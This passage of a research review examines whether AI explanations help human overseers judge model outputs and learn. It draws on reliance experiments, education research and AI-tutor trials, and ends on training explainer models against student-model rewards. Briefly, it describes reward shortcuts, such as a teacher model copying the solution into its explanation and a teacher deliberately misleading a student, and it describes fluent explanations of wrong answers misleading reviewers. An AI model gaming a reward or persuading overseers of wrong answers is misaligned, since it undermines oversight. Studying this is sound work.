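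To compare learning between groups that start at different levels, education researchers often use the *normalised gain*:

normalised gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

For U the gain is (0.72 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.3, and for P it is 0. A gain of 0.3 means readers now avoid 30% of the errors they used to make. Readers who went from 90% to 93% would have the same gain, which is reasonable, but at that level one or two lucky guesses can change the figure a lot. Correcting both scores for guessing doesn't change the gain, because the correction multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

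A high recovery rate can occur without a gain. If explanations point to the exact line that needs checking in every function, readers may catch most errors without ever learning to find that line themselves. That could be good enough for an overseer who always has explanations that reliably point to the right line.

### Experiments with the model's answer in view

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether the asking prices in 16 German listings were reasonable. Three automotive experts had determined the correct answers. Every participant saw an overall verdict from GPT-5.1, which was right on 75% of the listings. Some also saw an explanation, some saw the model's separate verdicts from the photos alone and the specifications alone, and some saw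 both.

| Shown with the overall verdict | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts rejected | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Separate verdicts, each explained | 77% | 35% | 67% |

With the fullest display, readers accepted right verdicts 9.6 points more often than with the barest, and rejected wrong ones 8.4 points less often. The ratio of the second change to the first is −0.88, and it would have been −1 if readers had simply agreed more often, by the same amount whether the model was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, most of the change was leniency, because the criterion fell from about −0.31 to −0.56 while discriminability rose only from about 0.31 to 0.38.

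Readers still made more correct judgements with the fuller displays, because they had been rejecting too much good advice. Someone who accepted every verdict would have been correct 75% of the time, which is better than any group managed. Explanations passed the preregistered test for improving accuracy (*p* = 0.025, one-sided), but showed no sign of making people better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The separate verdicts did more harm, because people took matching photo and specification verdicts as confirmation, even though the researchers had chosen the listings so that matching verdicts were right no more often than conflicting ones.

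*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports different results for different tasks. In the first task, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. They answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw either an explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the AI's answer, and could revise their choice each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation.

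Two larger experiments used separate groups of 20 students. Each student worked on ten hard problems, six of which the AI answered correctly. One experiment used the visual puzzles, and the other used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The table gives the results for the conditions most relevant to explanations. The accuracy figure in its first row follows from the other two columns.

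| Task and help | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: answer and model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: answer and probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT: answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
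| LSAT: answer and probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Cohen and colleagues call the first column agreement and the second recovery, but they define both terms more narrowly than usual. Agreement leaves out wrong answers, and recovery counts only readers who went on to choose the right option, not those who rejected a wrong answer to a puzzle and then picked another wrong one.

The puzzle results do not clearly show that explanations hide errors, because the differences between conditions were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.055 for recovery and 0.21 for agreement). With 20 people per group and four wrong answers each, even a gap of 21 points in recovery could be due to chance. The answers with explanations also came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while those with probabilities came from a specialised puzzle-solving network, so some of the network's errors may have been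 easier to catch.

On the LSAT questions, the model's explanations helped readers accept more right answers and correct more wrong ones. These readers were more accurate than the AI, which scored 60%, and more accurate than each of the other groups. This is good evidence against the idea that explanations only persuade. The evidence on recovery, meaning the correction of wrong answers, is weaker because the paper gives exactly the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which is probably a copying error. Readers also gave these explanations the highest ratings for clarity and understanding, so self-reports can agree with measured performance, but the ratings alone could not have shown that they did.

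Neither Mishra and colleagues nor Cohen and colleagues tested readers afterwards without the model, so it is unclear whether the LSAT readers learned something about spotting bad arguments or needed the explanation every time.

### When explanations make checking cheap

Effort may explain the gap between the puzzles and the LSAT questions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. If an explanation takes as much work to check as doing the task from scratch, a sensible person may skip it and accept the answer. If the explanation makes the answer much easier to check, people will use it and catch more errors.

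Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes, in which people looked for the exit with help from a simulated AI. When the task was harder, so that working alone took more effort, people used the explanations, and they followed wrong answers less often than people who saw only the AI's answer. When the explanations were harder to understand, people followed wrong answers more often. A larger bonus for being right reduced this overreliance. People would also give up money for an AI whose explanations were easier to understand. The researchers conclude that overreliance is partly a strategic choice.

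*In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2023) makes the related argument that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations in past studies did not let them do this. Suppose a model says that 8,051 is not a prime number. If it explains that 8,051 equals 83 × 97, anyone can check the answer with one multiplication, but if it explains that the number fails a standard test for primes, which is also true, they have to run the test to check.

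This would explain much of the evidence. An explanation of an LSAT answer can point to a gap in the argument, and the reader can check the text for it. An explanation of a visual puzzle describes shapes in words, which the reader has to turn back into shapes. Nothing in a car listing proves that a price is fair, so an explanation of the price gives the reader little to verify. Cohen and colleagues warn that their two tasks also differed in the AI system and the quality of the explanations, so they cannot say which difference mattered.

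The argument from effort convincingly explains when people catch errors with an explanation in front of them, but it explains much less about whether they learn from that explanation. Someone who multiplies 83 by 97 can be certain that 8,051 is not prime and still be no better at judging whether 8,053 is. The argument also gives little reassurance where there is no easy check, which may be common in the work that overseers find hardest.

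### Experiments that take the model away

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that the content of an explanation affects later unaided judgement. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. Natalie, for example, is 62, not very active, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates. An ordinary, one-sided explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, including that it is low intensity and that Natalie can do it indoors in a group. A *contrastive* explanation compares pilates with the answer people are likely to give, resistance training, and explains only that pilates is better because it does more for flexibility.

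The researchers predicted the likely answer with a simple model trained on choices that other people had made without help. They simulated the AI to control its errors, and it was right on 10 of 14 cases. Participants first did five cases alone, then the 14 with whatever help their group received, then five new cases alone. The table gives the share of wrong suggestions that participants followed and their scores on the final five cases, adjusted for their scores on the first five.

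| Help during the 14 cases | Wrong suggestions followed | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the reader's own answer, after they gave it | 59% | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted answer | 58% | 47% |

The group that saw contrasts with the predicted answer did significantly better alone than the group that saw one-sided explanations. If we use the 32% scored by the group without help as a stand-in for a starting score, the normalised gain is about 0.22 for the predicted contrast and 0.10 for the one-sided explanation, though the 0.10 gain could be due to chance.

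With the AI present, the same two groups were about equally accurate (56% and 58%) and followed the same share of its wrong suggestions. An experiment that tested people only with the AI present would have found no benefit from contrastive explanations. The explanations may have failed to reduce overreliance partly because of the design. Whenever the AI suggested a wrong exercise, the explanation compared it with another wrong exercise, usually a worse one. How much people learned did not correlate with how competent they felt, as expected from the illusion of explanatory depth.

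The researchers recruited 800 people and kept 628. Among other exclusions, they removed people who scored close to chance or repeatedly chose the same exercise, but they describe applying this rule only to the groups with AI help. That could exaggerate those groups' advantage over the group without help, though it should not affect the more interesting comparison between kinds of explanation. No group saw the AI's suggestions without explanations, so some of the learning may have come from seeing 14 suggested answers. The final test also followed within minutes.

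Earlier work suggests that a recommendation can hinder learning. Trattner summarises three experiments by Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina in which people judged the nutrients in meals. People learned from an AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation. When they decided first and then saw both a recommendation and an explanation, they learned no more than people who were only told whether they were right. Readers who are given the answer can skip the explanation. Contrastive explanations may work better because they address why the reader was about to choose something else.

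In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) let people ask for whatever help they liked. In their main experiment, 111 people played the end of an Othello game with a chat assistant, then played two similar endings alone. Another 100 people played all three without help. The researchers gave the assistant, GPT-5.5, the best next move each time so that its advice would be sound. It could explain the position, offer hints or just name the move.

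People who had the assistant finished with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for those without it. In the two later games, they averaged only 0.25 discs more than the comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more. They nevertheless rated their own success in those games higher than the comparison group did. Among the people who had help, those who did better with it tended to do worse without it.

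People who more often explained their own thinking while using the assistant later did better alone, and those who more often asked for the next move did worse. One player opened with "Where?!", typed "now?" four times and narrowly won in 68 seconds, then averaged 24 discs alone, well below the median of 28.5. Another, who described the assistant as not helpful, asked it about general principles and lost badly while using it, but later tied for the best unaided score in the study.

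These are correlations, and people who think aloud may be people who pay more attention to the board anyway. The measures of prior skill were too weak to rule this out. But the comparison with the group that had no help still shows that people can improve a lot with an assistant and keep little or none of that improvement without it.

The readers in all these experiments were beginners or had only everyday experience of the task. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach top chess players something that only a machine had learned. The machine was AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. The researchers searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept patterns that helped another AI learn to play similar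 positions and that seemed to be missing from human games.

Each pattern stood for a concept, and the researchers found positions that illustrated it. In one, most players would press an attack on the king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board. This is slow, but it is the only way to keep its advantage. Four leading grandmasters solved such positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions that used the same concepts. Each worked through 36 to 48 puzzles.

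The grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after the teaching than before. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes the results as suggesting an improvement. That caution is right, because only four grandmasters took part and no comparison group practised on the puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The later puzzles may also have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to look for surprising moves in general, since those kept turning out to be correct. Still, this is the most relevant experiment for overseers of systems that surpass them, because the answers were beyond what the learners would normally find. The grandmasters learned from examples, without written explanations, and this method may not work for people with less knowledge to draw on.

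### The design of a sound test

None of these experiments has every feature needed to show that explanations improve people's judgement.

| Experiment | Pre-test | Group with no help | Group with answers only | Wrong answers included | Tested without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohen and colleagues, puzzles in groups | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
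| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, Othello | First move only | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Schut and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

Suppose a company wants to know whether a model's explanations teach code reviewers to judge file-path checks. Reviewers first judge 20 functions alone to set a starting score. The company then randomly assigns them to three groups, and each group judges 20 more functions. The first group gets no help, the second sees the model's answers, and the third sees the answers with explanations. The first group shows how much people improve through practice, and the second shows how much more they learn from seeing answers. Only the third group's improvement beyond the second's counts as the effect of the explanations.

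The model should be wrong on perhaps five of the 20 functions, and its explanations should defend the wrong answers as fluently as the right ones. Otherwise we can't measure the recovery rate or tell whether readers are learning to judge or just to agree. All three groups then judge 20 new functions alone, and another 20 a month later. Different reviewers should get the sets of functions in different orders, so that an easy final set isn't mistaken for learning.

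Some items should require more than a verdict. Trattner proposes a *flip question*, in which readers see several changes to a case and pick the one that would change the right answer. For the invoice function, the options might be deleting the comment, renaming a variable or dropping the last slash from the folder name. A reviewer can copy the verdict "safe" from the model, but can't tell from it that the slash matters. Testing whether readers can predict the model's next answer would serve a different purpose, since the model may be wrong.

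The number of reviewers depends on how much their scores vary. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, a rough rule is

readers per group ≈ 16 × (σ / δ)²

where δ is the difference in average scores and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. If σ is 20 points, a difference of 12 points, like the one between U and P, takes about 45 readers per group. A difference of 4 points takes 400. Buçinca and colleagues had roughly 130 in each of the two groups that mattered most, which was about right for the difference they found. With 20 per group, Cohen and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations.

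The delayed test needs a larger starting sample because some reviewers won't come back. If more bored or discouraged reviewers drop out of one group than another, the group that lost them may seem to have learned more. Comparing the starting scores of those who return would reveal some of this bias, but not differences in who stayed motivated.

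## What education research says about explanations that teach

For decades, education researchers have given learners different kinds of help, then taken it away and tested who could solve new problems. Their work shows which features of an explanation help people do more on their own, and that learners are poor judges of how much an explanation has taught them.

### Worked examples

A worked example consists of a problem, the steps of its solution and the final answer:

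Solve (*a* + *b*) / *c* = *d* for *a*.

1. Multiply both sides by *c*: *a* + *b* = *cd*
2. Subtract *b* from both sides: *a* = *cd* − *b*

John Sweller and Graham Cooper compared worked examples with ordinary practice in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (1985). They gave students algebra problems in pairs. One group studied a worked solution to the first problem in each pair and then solved the second, while the other group solved both. Studying a solution took much less time than finding one, yet the students who had studied examples later solved problems with the same structure faster and with fewer mistakes. The advantage was limited to this near transfer and did not extend to problems with a different structure.

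The usual explanation is that people can hold only a few things in mind at once. Beginners facing an unfamiliar equation tend to compare it with the goal and search for a move that brings it closer. The education researchers Likourezos and Kalyuga note that this search puts a heavy load on working memory. A student may reach the right answer with no attention left to notice what kind of problem it was. An example removes the search, so the student can concentrate on the pattern, which in this case is that clearing the fraction first helps.

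*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 55 studies. On average, students who studied worked examples scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than students who learned in more usual ways, such as by solving practice problems. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with examples would score higher than about 68% of the comparison group. Results varied between studies, but the average effect is solid by the standards of education research.

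A model's explanation can be a worked example, though many aren't. "The function checks the folder, so it is safe" gives a verdict and a reason. A worked example would follow the request `../passwords.txt` through the code, showing what `realpath` returns and why the next line rejects it.

### When help gets in the way

Worked examples become less useful as learners improve. In *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Studying Worked Examples* (2001), Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues tested this with trainees in mechanical trades. Inexperienced trainees learned more from examples than from solving problems. As they gained experience, this advantage disappeared, and eventually they learned more from solving problems. In *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (2003), Kalyuga and colleagues described the same pattern for several other teaching techniques. Experienced learners already know the steps, but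 still have to spend effort reading them and matching them to what they know.

A later meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues (2025) covers 60 studies and almost 6,000 people, according to *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a Learning and the Brain article for teachers. Novices did better with more help, by about 0.5 standard deviations, and experienced learners did better with less, by about 0.4. An experiment with equal numbers of both would find an average benefit close to zero, because the novices' gains and the experienced learners' losses would nearly cancel out.

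The right amount of detail depends on the reader, which makes it hard to train a model to write one good explanation for everyone. A junior developer reviewing the invoice function may need to see what `realpath` does to the two dots in a path. A security engineer who has read hundreds of such checks wants to know whether the folder name ends in a slash, and a full walk-through makes that harder to find. A model rewarded by novice readers will probably learn to write explanations that experts find tiresome. The right amount also changes over time for the same reader, since a reviewer who learns from the first ten explanations needs less detail in the eleventh.

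### Giving the reader some of the work

Students differ greatly in how much they learn from the same example. Michelene Chi and colleagues (1989) asked students to think aloud while they studied worked examples in mechanics, then compared those who later solved problems well with those who did not. The good solvers explained many of the steps to themselves, working out when a step applied and which principle justified it. They also noticed when they did not understand. The poor solvers explained little, judged their own understanding less accurately, and relied heavily on the examples when solving problems.

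A correlation between explaining and learning could simply mean that better students explain more. To test this, Chi and colleagues, in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994), asked 14 eighth-grade students to explain each line of a text about the circulatory system as they read it, while another ten read the text twice. The students who explained improved more from the test before reading to the test after. Among them, all of those who explained most came to understand correctly how blood circulates, but many of the others did not. The groups were tiny, but Bisra, Liu and colleagues (2018) later combined 69 comparisons of learners with and without instructions to self-explain, and found an average benefit of 0.55 standard deviations. Researchers have also used the technique to help students read mathematical proofs.

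Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples helped less in studies that added prompts to self-explain. The studies may also have differed in other ways, such as the age of the students or the difficulty of the material. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a prompt will improve every explanation.

An explanation given to learners can also replace the one they would have worked out themselves. Schworm and Renkl reported this in *Computer-supported example-based learning: When instructional explanations reduce self-explanations* (2006). A model that explains every step thoroughly may leave the reader with no reason to work any of them out.

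One way to keep the reader working is to remove steps gradually, which education researchers call *fading*. Renkl, Atkinson and colleagues (2002) gave learners a complete example, then similar ones with more and more steps missing, until only a problem remained. In a classroom and in two laboratory experiments, fading led to better results on near-transfer problems than the usual alternation of complete examples and whole problems. Dropping the last steps first worked better than dropping the first ones, perhaps because the learner then starts from a line that is already correct. For the file-path checks, a model might explain the first function completely, leave out the verdict on the second, and on the third stop after saying what `realpath` returns.

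Readers can also learn from comparing examples. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak (1983) gave people a puzzle about a doctor who must destroy a tumour with rays. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Before attempting the puzzle, people read a story with the same structure. In one such story, a general cannot send his whole army down one mined road to a fortress, so he sends small groups down many roads.

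People who read one story often failed to apply it to the tumour puzzle. Gick and Holyoak found that asking them to summarise the story, telling them the underlying principle or showing them a diagram didn't help much. When people read two such stories and described what the stories had in common, a little under half solved the puzzle without a hint, compared with about a fifth of those who had read only one relevant story. The stated principle and the diagram were also very helpful when people read two stories.

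So a model that explains one function and adds the general rule may teach less than its developers expect. It could instead show the invoice function alongside a program that unpacks an archive. A file name inside an archive can also contain two dots, and the program may then write a file outside the intended folder. The two programs look different, and a reader who has to say what they share is more likely to recognise the problem in a third program.

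Overseers need to recognise bad work as well as good work, and mistakes can be useful examples. *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) reports that people learned more from wrong solutions when they also received an explanation of the error or a prompt to explain it themselves. In the studies that Barbieri and colleagues combined, however, correct examples alone had larger effects than sets that included incorrect ones.

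### The assistance dilemma

All of these techniques involve a trade-off between giving learners information and making them work it out themselves. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven (2007) called this the *assistance dilemma*. Learners who get too little help get stuck or practise mistakes, while those who get too much don't do the thinking themselves.

Koedinger and Aleven examined experiments with Cognitive Tutors, programs that follow a student's work step by step. According to LearnLab's *Does learning from worked-out examples improve tutored problem solving?*, these programs choose problems to suit what a student already knows, show whether each step is right and offer hints. In one experiment, Aleven and Koedinger had some geometry students name the rule that justified each step. These students did better on unfamiliar problems than students who only gave answers. The program still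 showed them whether they were right, but they had to supply the reasons themselves. But students can also click through a tutor's hints until the last one gives the answer away, then carry on without having thought about the problem.

Koedinger and Aleven argued that existing theories were too vague to supply a formula for the right amount of help, and they did not find one themselves. Part of the difficulty is the expertise reversal effect, in which the best amount depends on how much the learner already knows. In practice, a designer has to try several versions and test how learners perform once the help is removed.

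### What students feel they have learned

Learners cannot easily do this tuning themselves, because help that feels effective may not be. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned students in large introductory physics courses to two kinds of class with the same content and handouts. In one, experienced and highly rated instructors lectured. In the other, students worked on problems themselves and received feedback.

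Students in the active classes scored about half a standard deviation higher on a test of the material, but felt that they had learned less, by a similar margin. Deslauriers and colleagues think the students took the extra effort as a sign that they were learning badly. According to The Hechinger Report, some students told the researchers that the active classes felt "disjointed" and that they worried nobody would correct their mistakes. The researchers warn that a superstar lecturer could make students feel they were learning so much that they would choose lectures over classes that teach them more.

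This is direct evidence that people can prefer one explanation but learn more from another, even when the content is the same. If developers trained a model on these students' ratings, it would learn to lecture. The study is weaker evidence about fluency itself, because the students in the lectures also practiced less. The lectures might have taught just as much if exercises had followed them. A sensible conclusion is that a polished explanation can keep people from noticing that they haven't had the practice they need.

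The mismatch may shrink with experience. In the randomised trial *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that people who have completed a degree and a year of medical school may be better at judging their own learning. Professional overseers might be too, but the programmers and graduate students in many oversight experiments have similar amounts of education and still misjudge explanations.

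### Tutors that give answers and tutors that hold back

Trials of AI tutors are the part of this research closest to oversight, since the explanations come from language models. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each session, students practised mathematics they had already covered in class, then took an exam without any resources. All students could use their notes and textbook during practice. One group also had a plain chat interface to GPT-4, and another had a guarded version instructed to give teacher-designed hints instead of solutions.

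| Tutor | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guarded | 127% higher | About the same |

Bastani and colleagues report that students often asked the plain tutor for solutions and copied them, and did not think this had reduced their learning. Practice scores are like an overseer's accuracy with the model present, and anyone who saw only those scores would conclude that both tutors were a great success. Holding back the answer, as the guarded tutor did, prevented harm here but was not enough to produce a benefit. The guarded tutor more than doubled students' practice scores, but the exam showed no sign that it taught them more than their notes and textbook did.

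Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, found a similar gap in records of 26,811 Chinese secondary students. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and their scores on closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Students chose when to start, so other changes in their lives might explain part of the fall.

The best-known positive result comes from Harvard, where Kestin, Miller and colleagues taught 194 physics students one lesson with an AI tutor and another in an active-learning class, in random order (*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, 2025). According to Liang's *AI tutoring outperforms active learning*, students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in a median of 49 minutes against 60 for the class. The time saving means less than it seems to, because a class runs for its scheduled time however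 fast its students learn.

Kestin's tutor had instructions to encourage students to try each problem before it revealed the answer, KQED reports, and Kestin gave it the feedback notes he had prepared for his own class. The model therefore had expert explanations to work from and mostly had to deliver them at the right moment. The experiment shows that a well-designed tutor can teach a lesson very effectively, but it provides little evidence about explanations that a model has to devise itself.

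A plain chatbot can also help. In Contractor and Reyes (2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others. A week later they were still 0.21 ahead, though that difference narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (*p* = 0.068). They did not rate their own knowledge higher than the others did. Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating, as more students in the AI group admitted to breaking the rules on the first test, though nobody broke them on the second.

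Contractor and Reyes also read the chat logs to see what students used the AI for. The table shows, in standard deviations, how each kind of user compared with students who had no AI.

| Use of the AI | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay, same day | Essay, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To explain the topic | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| To explain and to write | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
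| To write the essay | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

Students who had the AI write for them handed in by far the best essays but showed no benefit from it a week later. The students chose how to use the AI, and only six or seven of them are in the last row, so the table alone proves little. But other trials have given learners the same tool and randomly assigned some to be guided in how they used it, for example by a prompt that withholds answers or a requirement to take notes. Contractor and Reyes found six such trials, and in four the guidance raised later test scores, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

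Larger trials in 2026 had encouraging results for AI tutoring but provide less evidence about explanations. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 7,200 students. Instructors built their own AI tools, and the researchers randomly chose which classes would use them first. Scores on exams without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations in the student-level analysis and 0.26 in the class-level analysis, both with wide margins of error. Most instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer, but the trial could not show which designs worked. Course evaluations showed no detectable change in satisfaction, so an instructor who relied on them would have missed the improvement.

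In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,383 people an hour of AI tutoring, human tutoring or unrelated videos between two tests of graduate-school admission questions. The AI tutors raised scores by about six percentage points more than the videos did, and on average they matched human tutors. Expert tutors also compared the models' lesson plans and practice problems. Some models that did poorly in these comparisons still taught as well as human tutors, so experts' opinions of an explanation may be a poor measure of how well it teaches. In the quantitative sessions, students who solved more practice problems learned more. The study had no group that practised without a tutor, so the practice may have mattered more than the models' explanations.

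Many learners make little use of AI tutors. *One Click Away* followed schools for two years after they received Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the teaching site Khan Academy. Mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as with the site's ordinary exercises. Students messaged the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. *AI Tutors in Higher Education* describes a semester-long trial with about 450 undergraduates in which an AI tutor had no significant effect on any measured outcome.

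### Minutes instead of weeks

Students have weeks to learn a subject, and most want to learn it or at least to pass, whereas an overseer may have only a few minutes to make a decision. Self-explanation, fading and comparison all take time now to improve judgement later, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how many similar cases the overseer will see. Suppose 30 extra minutes of study would raise a reviewer's unaided accuracy on file-path checks from 60% to 72%. Over the next 100 similar functions, the reviewer would avoid about 12 mistakes. Over only five, the reviewer would avoid less than one on average, and a second opinion would be a better use of the half hour.

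The assistance dilemma is also harder for overseers. A tutor can hold back an answer because the student loses nothing by waiting for it. But a reviewer who has to approve or reject a model's code needs to know what the model concluded, and would soon come to dislike a tool that only gave hints. One compromise is to ask reviewers for their own verdict before showing them the model's, but this uses some of the time the model was supposed to save.

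A more serious difference is that the explanations in these experiments were mostly true. Teachers had checked the worked examples, and the lecturers knew physics. Techniques that help people absorb a method would presumably help them absorb a wrong one too. If a model fluently explains that comparing the path before working out the real location is enough, a reviewer who studies the explanation carefully, practises the method and applies it to new functions will be worse off than one who skimmed it. Self-explanation might offer some protection, since Chi's good solvers noticed when a step made no sense to them. But people can also invent a justification for a false step.

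Teachers know their subject's common mistakes and can choose examples that expose them. When an AI produces work that no person could have produced, nobody may know which examples to pick or which steps a reader will misunderstand. Someone then has to test which explanations help, possibly on many readers.

An organisation could avoid some of these problems by separating learning from reviewing. Overseers might spend a few hours a month on past cases with known answers, using a tutor that makes them judge first and gradually withdraws its help. For real decisions, they could use whatever speeds them up. Pilots do roughly the same when they use simulators to practise skills they rarely get to use with the autopilot on.

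## Rewarding a model for what its student can do afterwards

Education researchers judge a tutor by what learners can do once the tutor has left. Developers can use the same measure as a training reward by replacing the learner with a second model, because a model can be taught and tested thousands of times a day. What the explaining model learns depends on which questions are on the test and what the student model can look at while answering.

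### The training loop

In each round of training, the model being trained (the explainer) writes an explanation or holds a conversation. A student model reads it and then takes a test, and the student's score becomes the explainer's reward. Developers usually keep the student's parameters fixed, so anything it takes from the lesson has to be in the text it can see during the test.

Suppose the explainer is working on the invoice function. The test could take several forms, and each gives the explainer a different easy way to score well.

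| Test question | What the student can see | Easiest way to score well |
|---|---|---|
| Is the invoice function safe? | The explanation | State the verdict |
| Is another function safe? | The explanation | State a rule that covers both functions |
| Is another function safe? | Only what the student itself wrote | Get the student to write down a rule it can use |

A student that believes whatever it reads will pass the first test, so that reward does little to favour understanding over persuasion.

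*Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes et al., 2022) optimised explanations so that student models trained on them would better predict another model's outputs on new examples. In *Can Language Models Teach?* (Saha et al., 2023), one language model explained a limited share of problems to a weaker one, which then also did better on later problems that came without explanations. When the researchers had the teacher deliberately mislead the student, the student's accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. A student's score can therefore expose a misleading teacher, provided the grader knows the right answers.

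### Teachers that start from the solution

Cetin, Zhao and Tang, at the company Sakana AI, used this kind of reward in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) to produce explanations for training other models. Developers usually get such explanations from a large model that has learned to solve hard problems itself. Cetin and colleagues instead gave a small model both the question and the correct solution, and trained it only to explain how to get from one to the other.

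The reward has two terms. The first measures how well the student can reproduce the solution after reading the explanation:

*r*₁ = average of log *p* + α × (lowest log *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to each token of the solution. The second measures how strange the explanation itself looks to a student that hasn't seen the solution:

*r*₂ = average of *D* + α × (highest *D*)

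where *D* compares two sets of predictions for each token of the explanation. The teacher makes its predictions with the solution in view, and the student makes its own from the question and the explanation so far. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose there are two ways to continue an explanation and the teacher gives one of them a probability of 90%. If the student gives it 60%, *D* is about 0.23. If the student gives it 1%, *D* is about 3.8. The full reward is

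*r* = *r*₁ − λ*r*₂

with λ at 3 and α at 0.01 in the experiments.

If the reward had only the first term, the teacher could copy the solution into the explanation, and the student would assign the solution a high probability because it had just read it. The second term penalizes this, since a student that has seen only the question would assign a low probability to the solution appearing at once. To avoid the penalty, the teacher has to make each step one that the student could have produced itself.

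Cetin and colleagues tested this by training a teacher without the second term, and it learned to repeat the solution. A student trained on its explanations averaged 34.1 on three sets of hard mathematics and science questions, down from 39.2 before any training. The "lowest" and "highest" parts of the formulas, which stop a teacher from hiding one hard step among many easy ones, matter less. Without them, the explanations became much longer, but the student still scored 47.4.

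The table compares students that learned from the full method with students that learned from the edited reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model roughly a hundred times larger than the 7-billion-parameter teacher.

| Student and number of explanations | Before | DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | Trained teacher's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 1,000 | 39.2 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion parameters, 17,000 | 39.2 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
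| 32 billion parameters, 1,000 | 53.2 | 65.6 | 71.4 |
| 32 billion parameters, 17,000 | 53.2 | 71.5 | 73.2 |

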